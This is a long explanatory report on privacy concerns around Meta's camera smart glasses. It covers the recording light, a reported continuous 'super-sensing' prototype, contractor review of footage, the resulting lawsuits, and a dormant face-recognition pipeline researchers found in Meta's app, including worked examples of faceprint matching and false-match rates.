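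The German weekly Jungle World reports that a man approached a woman named Zeina and asked her out. When she said she had a boyfriend, he asked whether she wanted a better one. She had not noticed a camera, but the exchange later appeared on social media. In a representative poll for the broadcaster SWR, 85% of respondents called covert filming a problem.

These accounts are testimony rather than court findings, but they are believable because the women are the best witnesses to what they noticed, and the videos exist. It is usually unclear from the accounts whether the wearer had hidden the light. This affects the remedy, because better tamper detection would help if the light was covered but not if people overlooked a working light.

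The Sydney videos are good evidence that this practice exists, but poor evidence of how often the light succeeds. If a bystander spots the light and walks away, there may be no clip worth posting, so a collection of posted videos will contain mostly failures. It will also miss covert footage that wearers keep to themselves.

SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) describes a criminal case in Boston in which witnesses said a man recorded children at a spray pool in August with a phone and a pair of camera-equipped sunglasses. He has pleaded not guilty to 69 charges of photographing children's intimate parts, and nothing has been proved. Other people at the pool noticed and confronted him. Witnesses said he had followed a family and moved his head up and down as he looked at the children, so his behaviour may have alerted people more than any light did.

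Egliston, a researcher who has criticised Meta's safeguards since 2021, told 404 Media that relying on a light and on wearers' good behaviour "leaves the burden on the people being filmed". The four steps support this, because the bystander has to notice the light, work out what it means and object, while Meta and the wearer have nothing more to do once it comes on.

### The comparison with phones

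Responding to HateAid's complaint, Meta said its safeguards "go beyond what any smartphone offers", according to Engadget's *German nonprofit files criminal complaint over Meta smart glasses privacy*. This is fair as a comparison of hardware, since phones generally have no outward light that blinks during a video. Anyone can film a stranger with a phone while pretending to read a message. One person quoted in Engadget's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* argued that the glasses are an easy target for outrage, and that it is harder to accept that "we're all being recorded all the time".

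But people can usually tell when someone is filming with a phone. CNIL points out that a person has to take a phone out and aim it, whereas glasses film whatever the wearer is looking at. Doczi, writing for the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, argues that people who see a camera can move out of the frame or ask its owner to stop. RMIT's *The dark side of smartglasses and public surveillance* notes that some early camera phones also made a shutter sound that their owners could not turn off. Meta's glasses can film without a raised arm and use a 2-millimetre light to signal recording. That light probably gives more notice than a phone sticking out of a shirt pocket and much less than one held at eye level.

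Meta can also point to doorbell cameras and hidden "nanny cams", many of which give visitors little warning. The comparison only partly helps Meta, because a doorbell camera stays in one place, where people can learn to avoid it. They cannot do that with a pair of glasses on a train.

An experiment could settle much of this. Actors would stand at set distances from passers-by, in sun and in shade, either holding up a phone, holding one low as if reading, or wearing the glasses with the light blinking or dark. Researchers would ask the passers-by what they had noticed. The actors would not need to film anyone, since the light only has to blink. If people noticed the blinking glasses about as often as the raised phone, the results would support Meta's comparison. If they noticed the blinking glasses no more often than the dark ones, the light would not be warning bystanders.

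## Continuous sensing and how it differs from recording

The recording light shows that someone has started the camera by pressing a button or speaking a command. Continuous sensing captures sound and images without a separate command each time. The prototype that the Financial Times described in July 2026 would listen all day and take a photo every few seconds. The wearer would choose the relevant part of the day only later, by asking a question.

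Under the plan Quiroz-Gutierrez relayed, Meta would not store the raw images and sound, and the wearer could not open them. The system would extract what SiliconANGLE calls metadata and keep that for an AI model to search. Reeves (2026), in *Meta Just Locked Down the Privacy Light*, describes this as one proposed design, so Meta may not have settled on it. SiliconANGLE reports that people inside the company disagree about whether to train AI models on the data.

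In its reply, Meta cited its Aria research glasses as an example of its approach to privacy. The second-generation Aria glasses combine cameras with motion sensors, a satellite receiver, a heart-rate sensor and a contact microphone that picks up the wearer's own voice. Because Aria has cameras, any privacy protection for the images must come from how they are handled after capture. For sound, software could use the contact microphone to keep the wearer's speech and discard everyone else's, which would be a real protection. But the glasses then could not tell the wearer what a friend had said at lunch, one of the reported uses of super-sensing. Meta did not say that the prototype uses any of Aria's technology.

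### Earlier reports and news since July

The project is more than a year older than the Financial Times story. According to Biometric Update, The Information reported in May 2025 that Meta was testing an early version. The feature would extend "live AI", a mode in which the assistant keeps running after a single command. Live AI lasted about 30 minutes on the glasses available then, and Meta wanted the new, optional feature to run for "hours", according to UploadVR.

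Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on facial recognition for its AI glasses* also describes recognising people by name as part of the 2025 version of super-sensing. Neither Quiroz-Gutierrez nor SiliconANGLE mentions this in covering the July 2026 report. Meta may have separated facial recognition from super-sensing, or the newspaper's sources may not have discussed it.

MIXED's *Meta reportedly planning to add facial recognition to Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* gave 2026 as the planned release year for two models, codenamed Aperol and Bellini. By July 2026, Reeves gave the date as late 2026 or early 2027. Battery life is a likely reason for any delay. TechRadar's *Meta’s super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works* says existing glasses already have the other hardware needed, and suggests that Meta chose photos over video to save power. Ordinary video at 30 frames a second would produce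 150 images in the five seconds between two photos. But Meta promises at most four hours of use from the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta, eight from its successor and nine from the Oakley Meta Vanguard, and none of those figures is for a camera that works all day.

In September, after reports that Meta was preparing glasses without a camera, Hall (2026) asked in *Meta's next smart glasses might not have a camera at all* whether the experiment with camera glasses was over. Meta continued the experiment, announcing a new camera model alongside the audio one six days later. The audio model does not show that Meta has given up on super-sensing either. Microphones alone could support the part of it that deals with conversations, though nobody has reported that Meta plans this.

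### From a photo to an answer

Meta has not published a design, but the reports describe how the process begins and ends, and ordinary AI methods suggest what would happen in between. The table separates the reported steps from the inferred ones.

| Step | What would happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Microphones run continuously and the camera takes a photo every few seconds | Reported |
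| Extraction | Software turns speech into text, and photos into descriptions or lists of numbers | Extraction of "metadata" reported; its form inferred |
| Deletion | The system discards the sound and photos | Reported that Meta would not store them; when and where they disappear is unknown |
| Storage | The extracted data go to Meta's servers, labelled with time and place | Upload reported by Reeves; labels inferred |
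| Retrieval | The wearer asks a question, software finds matching entries, and a model writes an answer | Questions reported; method inferred |

The system would have to keep more than the word "metadata" suggests. Metadata usually means information attached to a photo, such as when someone took it, and SiliconANGLE notes that it can include exact locations and device serial numbers. To tell a wearer what a colleague said over lunch, the system must also keep something of what was said.

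Suppose the wearer puts their keys on a bookshelf at 8:10 a.m. A photo shows the keys, and an image model generates the description "keys on the second shelf, beside a blue vase". It may also compute an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that is similar for photos with similar content. The system stores these with the time and deletes the photo. In the evening, the wearer asks where the keys are. Software converts the question into another embedding and finds the most similar stored ones. A language model then uses the best matches to answer.

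The most important unknown is where the extraction takes place. If it runs on the glasses or the wearer's phone, the photos never have to leave those devices. If it runs on Meta's servers, as it does today when a wearer asks the assistant about something in view, every photo must go to Meta before anyone can delete it. Meta could keep a promise not to "store" the raw material in either case. Reeves's description, in which only the metadata are uploaded, suggests that extraction happens on the wearer's devices, but it comes from a minor site's summary of a newspaper report.

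The reports give the interval between photos only as "every few seconds". If it is five seconds, the camera takes 50,400 seconds ÷ 5 = 10,080 photos in a 14-hour day. A person sitting opposite the wearer in a café for 40 minutes could appear in 480 of them. A million wearers would take about ten billion photos a day.

Meta would also have good engineering reasons to delete the photos, even if nobody cared about privacy. A day's photos, at one megabyte each, would fill about ten gigabytes, while a 50-word description of every photo would need only about three megabytes. A year of descriptions would take up roughly a ninth of the space of one day's photos, so Meta could cheaply keep them for decades.

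### What a continuous memory would be for

People who want continuous sensing argue that nobody knows in advance what they will forget. A wearer who remembered to take a photo when putting down their keys would probably also remember where the keys were. Capture on command therefore fails when a memory aid would help most, and only a device that captures without a command can help in those cases.

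In the reports' examples, the assistant could find lost keys, summarise the day or repeat something someone said earlier. It could also act before the wearer asks, for instance by reminding them to stop at a shop for a missing ingredient, as UploadVR relayed in 2025. Android Authority (2026) describes the wider aim as giving the AI enough context to answer questions. Today, a wearer who asks "Do I need milk?" has to look into the fridge with the assistant running. With super-sensing, the assistant could use a photo taken at breakfast.

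The case is much stronger for some people with disabilities. A person with a brain injury may forget a conversation within the hour, and someone in the early stages of dementia may ask the same question several times a day and be embarrassed by it. A blind person could ask where they had left a cup without calling a friend. The feature could make these wearers less dependent on other people, and asking a relative to keep track of everything instead would also reduce their privacy.

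Because Meta doesn't discuss the prototype, there are no published results on how often its answers are right. Some errors could be harmful. For example, swallowing a pill takes a couple of seconds and could happen between two photos. If the wearer then asked whether they had taken their medicine and the assistant answered "no", they might take a second dose.

The benefits also differ in how much they require from bystanders. To find keys, a system needs only the last place it detected them. It could run on the phone, track a few objects chosen by the wearer, and delete everything else immediately. A system that remembers conversations cannot work this way, because the wearer wants to keep other people's words. The case for such a system is stronger for wearers with a disability than for the general public in this respect, because relatives and carers usually know about the condition and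 can agree to the device in advance, while the people a commuter overhears on a train cannot.

### Whether it counts as recording

Those who argue that super-sensing is not recording say that recording harms people because it produces a file that someone can replay, share or leak. They reason that super-sensing leaves no such file, because the system deletes the photos and sound, so bystanders do not need the same warning.

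Continuous sensing is not "recording" in the narrow sense if the glasses delete the images. Deletion would also prevent anyone from posting a clip to mock a stranger, and a thief who broke into the account would find no pictures of the wearer's bedroom.

Whether deleting sensor data protects a bystander depends on what the software writes down first, which varies a good deal from one situation to another. A stenographer who types every word of a court hearing has made a record of it, although no sound survives, and the people in the room could rightly say they had been recorded.

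For example, a colleague might tell the wearer over lunch that she has a job offer and has not told their manager. The system deletes the sound but keeps a line of text with the time, the place, her name and the offer. The wearer can retrieve that line months later, and so could anyone else with access to the account, such as a suspicious partner. A court might order its disclosure, and Meta could have access too, depending on how it encrypts the data. The colleague cannot look up the entry and may not know it exists. If the software has written that she accepted the offer when she was only considering it, nobody can check the entry against the deleted sound.

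A defender of the technology can fairly reply that the wearer heard the news anyway and could have written it in a diary. That defence covers only what the wearer noticed, and the microphones would also pick up the couple at the next table, whom the wearer was ignoring. Text about them would include things that were never in the wearer's memory. A system could try to drop speech that isn't addressed to the wearer, although Meta's has not been reported to do so.

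In a medical waiting room, deletion protects people less. A 20-minute wait produces 240 photos. Blurring every face would not protect a man whose name the receptionist calls out beneath a sign that says "Oncology", because the name identifies him and the sign suggests why he is there. The location alone reveals something about the wearer.

Meta already bars its own prototype testers from using the devices where people expect privacy, including bathrooms, places of worship and doctors' offices. Customers are much harder to supervise. Meta could make the glasses pause automatically near a clinic, but a wearer with memory problems may most want to remember what the doctor said.

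The argument is strongest for a child in the background at a playground. In five minutes the camera might catch the child in 60 photos, and the software might reduce them all to "children playing near the swings". Nothing in that phrase would help anyone find or recognise the child. Deleting the photos would also prevent future software from searching them. The protection fails if the system computes a faceprint before it deletes the photo, or keeps details such as the name on a school bag.

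So the argument succeeds against the harms that images cause, and fails as a reason to leave bystanders uninformed. The colleague at lunch would want to know about the device whether it kept her voice or only her news. (Whether the law treats such extracted data as hers is a separate matter, which depends heavily on where she lives.)

### The argument for leaving the light off

Meta's existing promise about the recording light would not cover super-sensing, because the wearer never receives the photos. Tom's Guide's *I praised Meta’s smart glasses privacy update yesterday* gives "LED fatigue" as the reason for leaving the light off. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta had made the same point in its 2025 policy paper, saying that people would stop noticing the light if it blinked all the time.

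This argument has some merit, because a bystander cannot tell from a light that blinks all day when the wearer has started filming a video to keep, which is the capture most likely to end up online. But it follows that continuous sensing needs its own signal, such as a steady dim light in a different colour. This is feasible in principle, since the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta already glows dimly when the assistant uses the camera. The signal would drain some power and share the present light's weaknesses in bright sun.

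A permanent signal might also make people avoid the wearer. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, most bystanders said they would avoid a camera they knew was recording them. If friends moved away from the glowing glasses, wearers might stop using them, and Meta has a commercial interest in preventing that. No executive gives this reason in any of the reports. It would be a poor reason, because the people who would leave if they knew about the sensing are the ones who most need to be told.

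### What happened to footage shared with Meta AI

Bystanders would have to take Meta's word that it had deleted anything, because they could not check. The best evidence of what such assurances cover comes from Nairobi, where workers at Sama, an outsourcing company, labelled images and sound from the glasses to train Meta's AI. The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published the workers' accounts in February 2026, after an investigation with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa. Part of the job was to draw boxes around objects in the images and name them, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*.

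Besides the sex and bathroom scenes, workers described seeing bank cards and people changing clothes. *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Dupré, 2026) quotes one worker as saying of the people in the videos, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." Fortune (2026) reported that someone had left the glasses on a bedside table, where they filmed a partner who had never agreed to be filmed.

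Meta confirmed the human review and said that its privacy policy discloses it. The only evidence of what the workers saw is their testimony, but several gave the reporters similar accounts. According to the plaintiffs who later sued Meta, some workers also saw recognisable faces, which would mean that Meta's filter for identifying information did not work reliably. The Decoder reported that wearers cannot turn this processing off, so they can be sure of avoiding it only by not using the AI features, an option bystanders do not have.

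Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the Swedish reports, according to BBC reporting cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The 1,108 affected workers got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. On March 31, Kenya's data-protection commissioner confirmed that the office had opened an investigation on its own initiative, HapaKenya (2026) reported. The Next Web mentions another investigation in Britain.

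The practice continued after the contract ended. In September, a Meta spokesperson told Hong that if people use Meta AI, "we may review that data" to improve products (*‘Feeding the beast’*, 2026).

If super-sensing really deleted its raw material, reviewers could not watch it, so the system would be safer than the one the Kenyan workers described. But engineers need the original photo to check whether a description of it is accurate, and they cannot train a better image model on deleted photos. The reported disagreement inside Meta over training is therefore about how much to delete. If Meta kept one photo in a thousand to check quality, a million wearers would supply about ten million photos a day for review. Some would show bedrooms, and because wearers would not have chosen when the photos were taken, the share of such images could well be higher than it is now.

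### The lawsuits over the footage

On March 4, 2026, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu sued Meta and Luxottica of America in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending footage to contractors. Truth in Advertising's *Meta AI “Smart” Glasses* lists several similar suits that followed that month. One plaintiff, Peter Canady, alleges in the *Canady v Meta and Luxottica complaint* (2026) that the glasses make and keep recordings even when users don't intend to record.

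The plaintiffs seek to bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In July, the judge chose three law firms to lead it, according to Daily Journal's *Chen taps Cotchett team to lead Meta AI glasses privacy class action* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *US litigation over privacy of Meta AI glasses gets lead plaintiff counsel* that the claim that Meta had made privacy a selling point influenced that choice. By September, more than 70 users of the glasses were suing, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026).

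On August 31, the plaintiffs amended their complaint to include people who had never bought or worn the glasses. Their argument bears directly on continuous sensing. They say that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". The recording light at best alerts people to the filming, and on this view, agreeing to be filmed does not mean agreeing that Meta may store the video, that a worker abroad may watch it, or that a model may learn from it.

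Legal claims over advertising suit bystanders poorly, because bystanders bought nothing in reliance on an advertisement. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg asks whose privacy a company means when it sells a product "designed for privacy". Few bystanders can show that they were in footage that Meta reviewed, because Meta and its contractors hold the evidence. Super-sensing would make this even harder, since deleting a photo would also destroy the proof that it had existed.

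Meta told Hong that it disagrees with the allegations and "will fight them", and that it reviews data as many other companies do. The comparison may be accurate, but it does not address the concerns of bystanders, who are not customers of any of these companies when they walk past a pair of glasses.

In early October the case was still at an early stage. Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* describes a consolidated suit with a proposed class of bystanders. There had been no reports of a ruling on whether the claims could proceed, and no court had found that Meta did what the plaintiffs allege.

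Later that month, a user filed a separate suit alleging that his glasses had recorded several conversations even though he had not said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. If they did, it may have been accidental, since voice assistants sometimes mistake ordinary speech for their trigger phrase. Such a recording is a fault that Meta can try to fix on today's glasses, whereas super-sensing glasses would collect conversations without a command as part of their normal operation.

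### The August patent

The patent document published on August 13, 2026 describes glasses that recognise people and assemble highlight reels. Cox saw in it new insight into what Meta "may be planning". The design differs from super-sensing because it would have to keep footage and give it to the wearer, since a highlight reel of a dinner party consists of video clips. The reported super-sensing prototype would do neither. The closest feature Meta has released to the one in the patent document is autocapture, which films and edits by itself after one command, although Meta has not said that autocapture recognises anyone.

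A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a time, but it does not oblige the owner to build anything. Companies often file early and broadly so that they file before their competitors. The document may also no longer reflect Meta's thinking. American patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, so if this is an application on the normal schedule, Meta filed it around February 2025, before the first reports of super-sensing. The document shows that people at Meta had worked out how to combine automatic filming with facial recognition and thought the idea worth protecting. A budget, a release date or working code in an app would be better evidence of a plan. Researchers did find such code for facial recognition.

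## Facial recognition in Meta's app and how it works

Meta was planning facial recognition for the glasses about a year before outsiders found the code. Kashmir Hill and colleagues reported the plan in the New York Times on February 13, 2026, in *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition Technology to Its Smart Glasses*. Their sources included a memo from Reality Labs, the Meta division that works on the glasses. SAN's *Why Meta is waiting for the right moment to introduce smart glasses* dates the memo to May 2025. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, cited the New York Times article in a letter urging the Federal Trade Commission to act.

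The feature, then spelled "Name Tag", would let wearers identify people and get information about them through the assistant. According to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*, Meta intended to release it at a conference for the blind before offering it to everyone. The memo recommended launching in a "dynamic political environment", when privacy groups would be busy with other issues. This timing suggests that Meta expected opposition. Still, the memo shows only what people in one division intended in May 2025, and Meta had not released the feature a year later.

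Meta was also considering whom the glasses should recognise. One option was people the wearer is already connected to on Facebook or Instagram, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta plans facial recognition feature for smart glasses* (2026). Wearers would then not have to add anyone's face themselves, because Meta could compute faceprints from photos it already has. A Facebook friend the wearer had not met for ten years could be among the people the glasses recognise, without knowing it.

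### What WIRED and Buchodi found

WIRED's June 4 report showed that Meta had turned the plan into software. Horne (2026) reports in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that Meta had begun adding the main components, including three AI models, to the glasses' phone app in January. A May version of the app appeared to rename the feature "Connections" and invited wearers to "remember the people you met". During these months, Meta said publicly that it was still "thinking through" facial recognition.

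On the same day, a researcher who publishes as Buchodi released a more technical analysis, *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026). Buchodi examined version 273.0.0.21 of the Android app and got the recognition software to run. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, then confirmed the findings by reading the code without running it. Three separate examinations leave little doubt that the software existed. Buchodi's is the most useful for understanding the software because it gives file names, sizes and test results that others could check.

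### From a photo to a name

In the version Buchodi examined, the recognition ran on the phone.

| Step | Software | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | SCRFD, 3.4 MB | Finds the faces in a photo |
| Crop and align | KPSAligner, 117 KB | Cuts out each face and puts it in a standard position |
| Compute a faceprint | SFace, 96 MB | Converts the face into 2,048 numbers |
| Compare | A database on the phone | Finds the most similar faceprint in the reference set |
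| Notify | An Android notification | Shows the wearer the name |

The second step corrects for tilted heads and different distances from the camera. The aligner uses a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, to rotate and scale each face so that these features end up in about the same place. Without this step, the next model could treat a tilted face as a different person's.

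SFace, the main model in the process, turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers. Developers train a model of this kind on many photos of people whose identities they know, adjusting it until two photos of the same person produce similar lists and photos of different people produce dissimilar ones. The numbers are useful only as a whole list, since no single number represents a feature such as the width of the nose. Meta's version is much larger than the public one, which takes up about 40 megabytes and produces between 128 and 512 numbers.

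As Buchodi acknowledged, models that detect faces and compute faceprints do not by themselves prove that an app recognises anyone. The database is much stronger evidence, because its table for people had a field for their names, which an app that detected faces only to focus a camera would not need. A separate table for faces linked each one to a person. The database's search index accepted lists of exactly 2,048 numbers, the length that Meta's SFace produces.

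### Comparing two faceprints

The database compares faceprints by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For faceprints *a* and *b*, each with *n* numbers, the formula is:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of *a*₁² + *a*₂² + … + *a*ₙ². Dividing by the lengths means that only direction affects the result, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The faceprint that Buchodi inspected already had a length of almost exactly 1, so for faceprints like it the top half of the formula alone gives almost the same result.

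Suppose faceprints had only three numbers, and the reference set contained one person, Maya, stored as (2, 1, 2). The wearer meets Maya again in different light, and the model computes (2, 2, 1). Both faceprints have a length of √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so their similarity is (2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1) ÷ (3×3) = 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. A stranger then walks past with the faceprint (1, −2, 2), which also has a length of 3. Its similarity to Maya's stored faceprint is (2 − 2 + 4) ÷ 9 = 4 ÷ 9, or about 0.44.

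The software still needs a threshold for how similar two faceprints must be to count as a match, because some stored face will always be the closest, even to a stranger. At 0.6, the software recognises Maya and ignores the stranger. At 0.4, it also identifies the stranger as Maya, which is a false match. At 0.9, it fails to recognise Maya, which is a miss. A developer who wants fewer false matches must accept more misses, unless the model improves.

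Real faceprints leave far more room between people. Two random lists of 2,048 numbers would nearly always have a similarity between about −0.07 and 0.07. But faces are not random, and siblings' faces are especially similar, so developers have to measure the rate of false matches on photos of real people rather than calculate it from geometry.

### The test with a photo of Michel Foucault

Buchodi ran the software on a 1970 portrait of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, once with an empty reference set and once with a single stored faceprint. Before the runs, Buchodi counted the database's entries and computed a checksum of its contents to see afterwards what the software had written and where.

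With the stored faceprint, the phone displayed a notification titled "Person recognized" with the text "Recognized Michel Foucault", and the software saved nothing new about the face. With the empty set, the phone displayed no notification, but the software saved two files, a picture of the cropped and aligned face and its faceprint, in a folder called "NameTagsPending".

The second result matters more to bystanders, since most of the people a wearer passes would not be in the reference set. Buchodi found that the files were unencrypted and remained after the phone restarted, although the folder's permissions kept other apps out. The folder's name suggests that the faces were saved to be named later. The software could then attach a name to a saved face, whether the name came from the wearer or from Meta.

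A more innocent explanation is that the software may have to hold unknown faces for a short time, so that it has a recent picture of David if the wearer says "this is David, remember him". The main concern would then be how soon it deletes the other faces. If it deleted none, a wearer who passed 500 unknown faces a day would collect more than 180,000 pictures and faceprints in a year.

Buchodi stated the test's main limits. The feature did not appear on an ordinary account, and the app lacked the screen that the notification should have opened. To start the process, Buchodi had to call the relevant code directly and give it a photo. So the test did not show that the feature was active for ordinary users, or that it ever received images from a pair of glasses.

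Buchodi also did not see Meta send anyone's identity data to the phone. The database was in a folder managed by Meta's system for syncing data between devices, and Buchodi judged that the folder was designed to be filled remotely. That could mean copying a wearer's own contacts to a new phone or delivering faceprints that Meta had computed from Facebook photos. The same code would work for both, so it is impossible to tell from the code alone whom the glasses would have recognised.

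The test also showed very little about accuracy, because the stored set contained only one face and the photo was a posed portrait. If Buchodi made the stored faceprint from the same portrait, a match was almost certain.

### Why small error rates grow

A false-match rate is the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people when it compares their faceprints. Call this rate *f*. A stranger avoids a false match with one stored face with probability 1 − *f*, and with all *N* stored faces with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*, if the comparisons are independent. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

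1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Meta has not published error rates for NameTag, so this example assumes *f* is one in a million. With 1,000 faces in the reference set, the chance of a false match for each stranger is about 0.1%. A wearer who passes 500 strangers a day would get about one false match every two days. The table shows what happens as the reference set grows.

| Faces in the reference set | Chance of a false match for each stranger | Strangers falsely matched per day, out of 500 |
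|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 316 |
| 100,000,000 | Almost 100% | 500 |

In the last row, every stranger would match about 100 wrong people. Showing only the closest match would not help, because the stranger is not in the set. The developer would need a false-match rate of one in a billion to get back to one false match every two days with a million stored faces. The stricter threshold would also fail to recognize more people who are in the set.

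A small set of reference faces is also easier to store. Each faceprint Buchodi found takes up 8,192 bytes, so 1,000 of them need about 8 megabytes, less than many short videos. A hundred million would need 819 gigabytes, more than most phones can hold. Compression would reduce this, but a search of everyone on Facebook would almost certainly have to run on Meta's servers. The software Buchodi tested was much better suited to recognising people the wearer knows than to identifying strangers on the street.

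Even with a small reference set, the reliability of a notification depends on where the wearer is. Suppose that 20 of the 500 people a wearer sees at work are in the reference set of 1,000, and the software recognises 18 of them. It also produces about 0.5 false matches among the other 480, so roughly 97% of the notifications are right. If the wearer went on holiday to a city where they knew nobody, the software would still produce a false match every two days, and every notification would be wrong, even though it would use the same words as the ones at work.

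Combining NameTag with continuous sensing would further increase the risk of false matches. A stranger opposite the wearer in a café could appear in 480 photos, each producing a slightly different faceprint. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match with a set of 1,000 would rise from 0.1% for one photo to about 38% for all 480. In practice it would rise much less, because photos of one person in one chair are very similar. A developer could also require several matching photos before showing a name.

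A wrong name may only be embarrassing at a party, but it is more serious if the wearer has stored the face of a violent former partner and the software mistakes an innocent man on the train for him.

### Accuracy in tests and on the street

A false match rate of one in a million is realistic for good software under good conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms submitted by developers, uses this rate as a benchmark for comparing pairs of visa photos. By 2025, the leading algorithms missed well under 1% of pairs showing the same person at that rate. In NIST's 2018 tests of large database searches, which used 26.6 million portrait photos, the best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014.

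Those results are for the best algorithms, and a model small enough for a phone may not do as well. They also depend on the photos. For a visa photo, a person faces the camera in even light, keeps still and takes off their sunglasses. Someone walking past a pair of glasses isn't posing for the camera, and the wearer's head is moving too.

Distance makes recognition harder still. If the glasses took a photo 3,000 pixels wide that covered 75 degrees, a face 15 centimetres wide would span about 115 pixels at three metres but only 43 at eight. The public version of SFace works on faces 112 pixels across, so software would have to enlarge the more distant face, which would not add detail.

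NIST has measured the effect of such conditions, although the results are old. In *Face In Video Evaluation*, Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017) tested algorithms on video of people who were not posing. At an airport boarding gate, where passengers walk towards the camera one at a time, the best algorithm identified 94.4% of them. At a sports venue, the leading algorithms identified between 36% and 87%, depending on where the camera was. Today's algorithms would surely do better in both places, but the sports venue, which is closer to what the glasses would see, would probably still be harder.

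Poor images mainly cause missed matches, which do little harm to a bystander. They can also cause false matches, because blurring removes the details that distinguish one face from another.

False-match rates also differ between demographic groups, by a factor of 10 to more than 100 in many of the algorithms that Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. Many of the algorithms produced more false matches for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. With a rate 100 times higher, the wearer with 1,000 stored faces would get about 48 false matches a day instead of one every two days. Newer algorithms may have narrowed these gaps, but no one can tell how large they are in NameTag unless Meta publishes its error rates by group.

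### The removal of the code

The June 5 app update, released a day after WIRED's report, removed the models, the databases and the code for the "Person recognized" alerts, according to EFF. *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026) reported the deletion on June 8.

Meta denied that the timing had anything to do with the report, The Next Web wrote. That is hard to believe, because the software had been in the app for about five months and Meta removed it the day after the report was published. But the removal doesn't show that Meta has given up on the feature. EFF noted that the company would not tell WIRED whether NameTag might return, or what it had done with any data collected in internal tests.

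### What Meta has said about NameTag

Meta's statements are more consistent with the code than with each other. A few weeks before the WIRED report, a spokesperson said that if Meta released such a feature, it would first take "a very thoughtful approach", according to PC Gamer's *Reports suggest Meta was working on another facial recognition feature*. On June 4, another spokesperson, Ryan Daniels, called the findings "merely evidence" that Meta was exploring such features. Daniels also said that nothing had shipped to consumers, that Meta had made no final decision, and that it was "not building a central face database", Horne reported.

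Meta could keep its promise about a central database and still send each phone the faceprints of the wearer's Facebook friends, because each phone would hold its own small set. A promise that the glasses will recognise only people who have agreed to it would be more informative for bystanders, but Daniels did not make one.

Andy Stone, Meta's communications chief, also called WIRED's reporting "shoddy" and "intellectually dishonest", and Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, called it "incredibly misleading". In July, Bosworth confirmed in an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson that Meta was exploring the feature. Social Media Today concluded that the earlier denials were "blatantly untrue". That is slightly too strong, at least for Daniels and for Stone's later statement, since both acknowledged that Meta was exploring the idea. But readers who heard only the attacks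 on WIRED could reasonably have thought that it had found nothing.

Bosworth's account is the most detailed description of the feature that Meta has given. The glasses would recognise only people the wearer had met in person while wearing them, either because those people introduced themselves or because the wearer said something like "this is David, remember this person". The data would be "encrypted locally to your device". Bosworth mentioned blind people and people with brain injuries as likely users, and also people at parties who have forgotten a name. (Whether these benefits justify the feature is a separate question.)

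The "Connections" text in the May version of the app fits this description. The rest of the software fits it less well, because it saved the face of a person nobody had introduced, without encryption. These behaviors could be shortcuts in an unfinished prototype that Meta would fix before a release, or Meta may have narrowed the design after the criticism in June. Someone outside the company would have to repeat Buchodi's test on the finished feature to find out whether it saves the faces of people the wearer has not asked it to remember.

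Under Bosworth's design, the wearer could still choose to store David's face without his consent. David may not know that someone he met at a party also saved his faceprint to their phone.

### Developments since July

On September 11, AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reported that two parents and their children, in Illinois and California, had sued Meta over the unreleased software. Buchodi found no sign that the feature was active for ordinary users, so the families will need other evidence if they claim that it processed the children's faces.

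Meta did not announce facial recognition for the glasses at its annual conference on September 23, according to *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a list of everything the company announced there. In September, virtual.reality.news also reported that Meta had not announced NameTag as a product since removing the code.

Meta could restore the software to glasses that people already own through an ordinary app update, which would not take much engineering. The three models total about 100 megabytes, and the phones in Buchodi's analysis received them as a separate download from Meta.

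## The arguments for and against glasses that recognise faces

Bosworth's case for facial recognition is about a wearer who has forgotten David's name. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is worried about a stalker who learns the name of the woman in the next seat on the subway. Much of the software would be the same in both cases. What differs is whose faceprints are in the reference set and who decided to put them there, which gives three designs:

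| Design | Whose faces the glasses can name | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed enrolment | People who have agreed to let this wearer's glasses recognise them | The person recognised |
| Known people | The wearer's contacts, or people the wearer has met, whether or not they agreed | The wearer or Meta |
| Public profiles | Anyone with a public account or photo online | Whoever builds the reference set |

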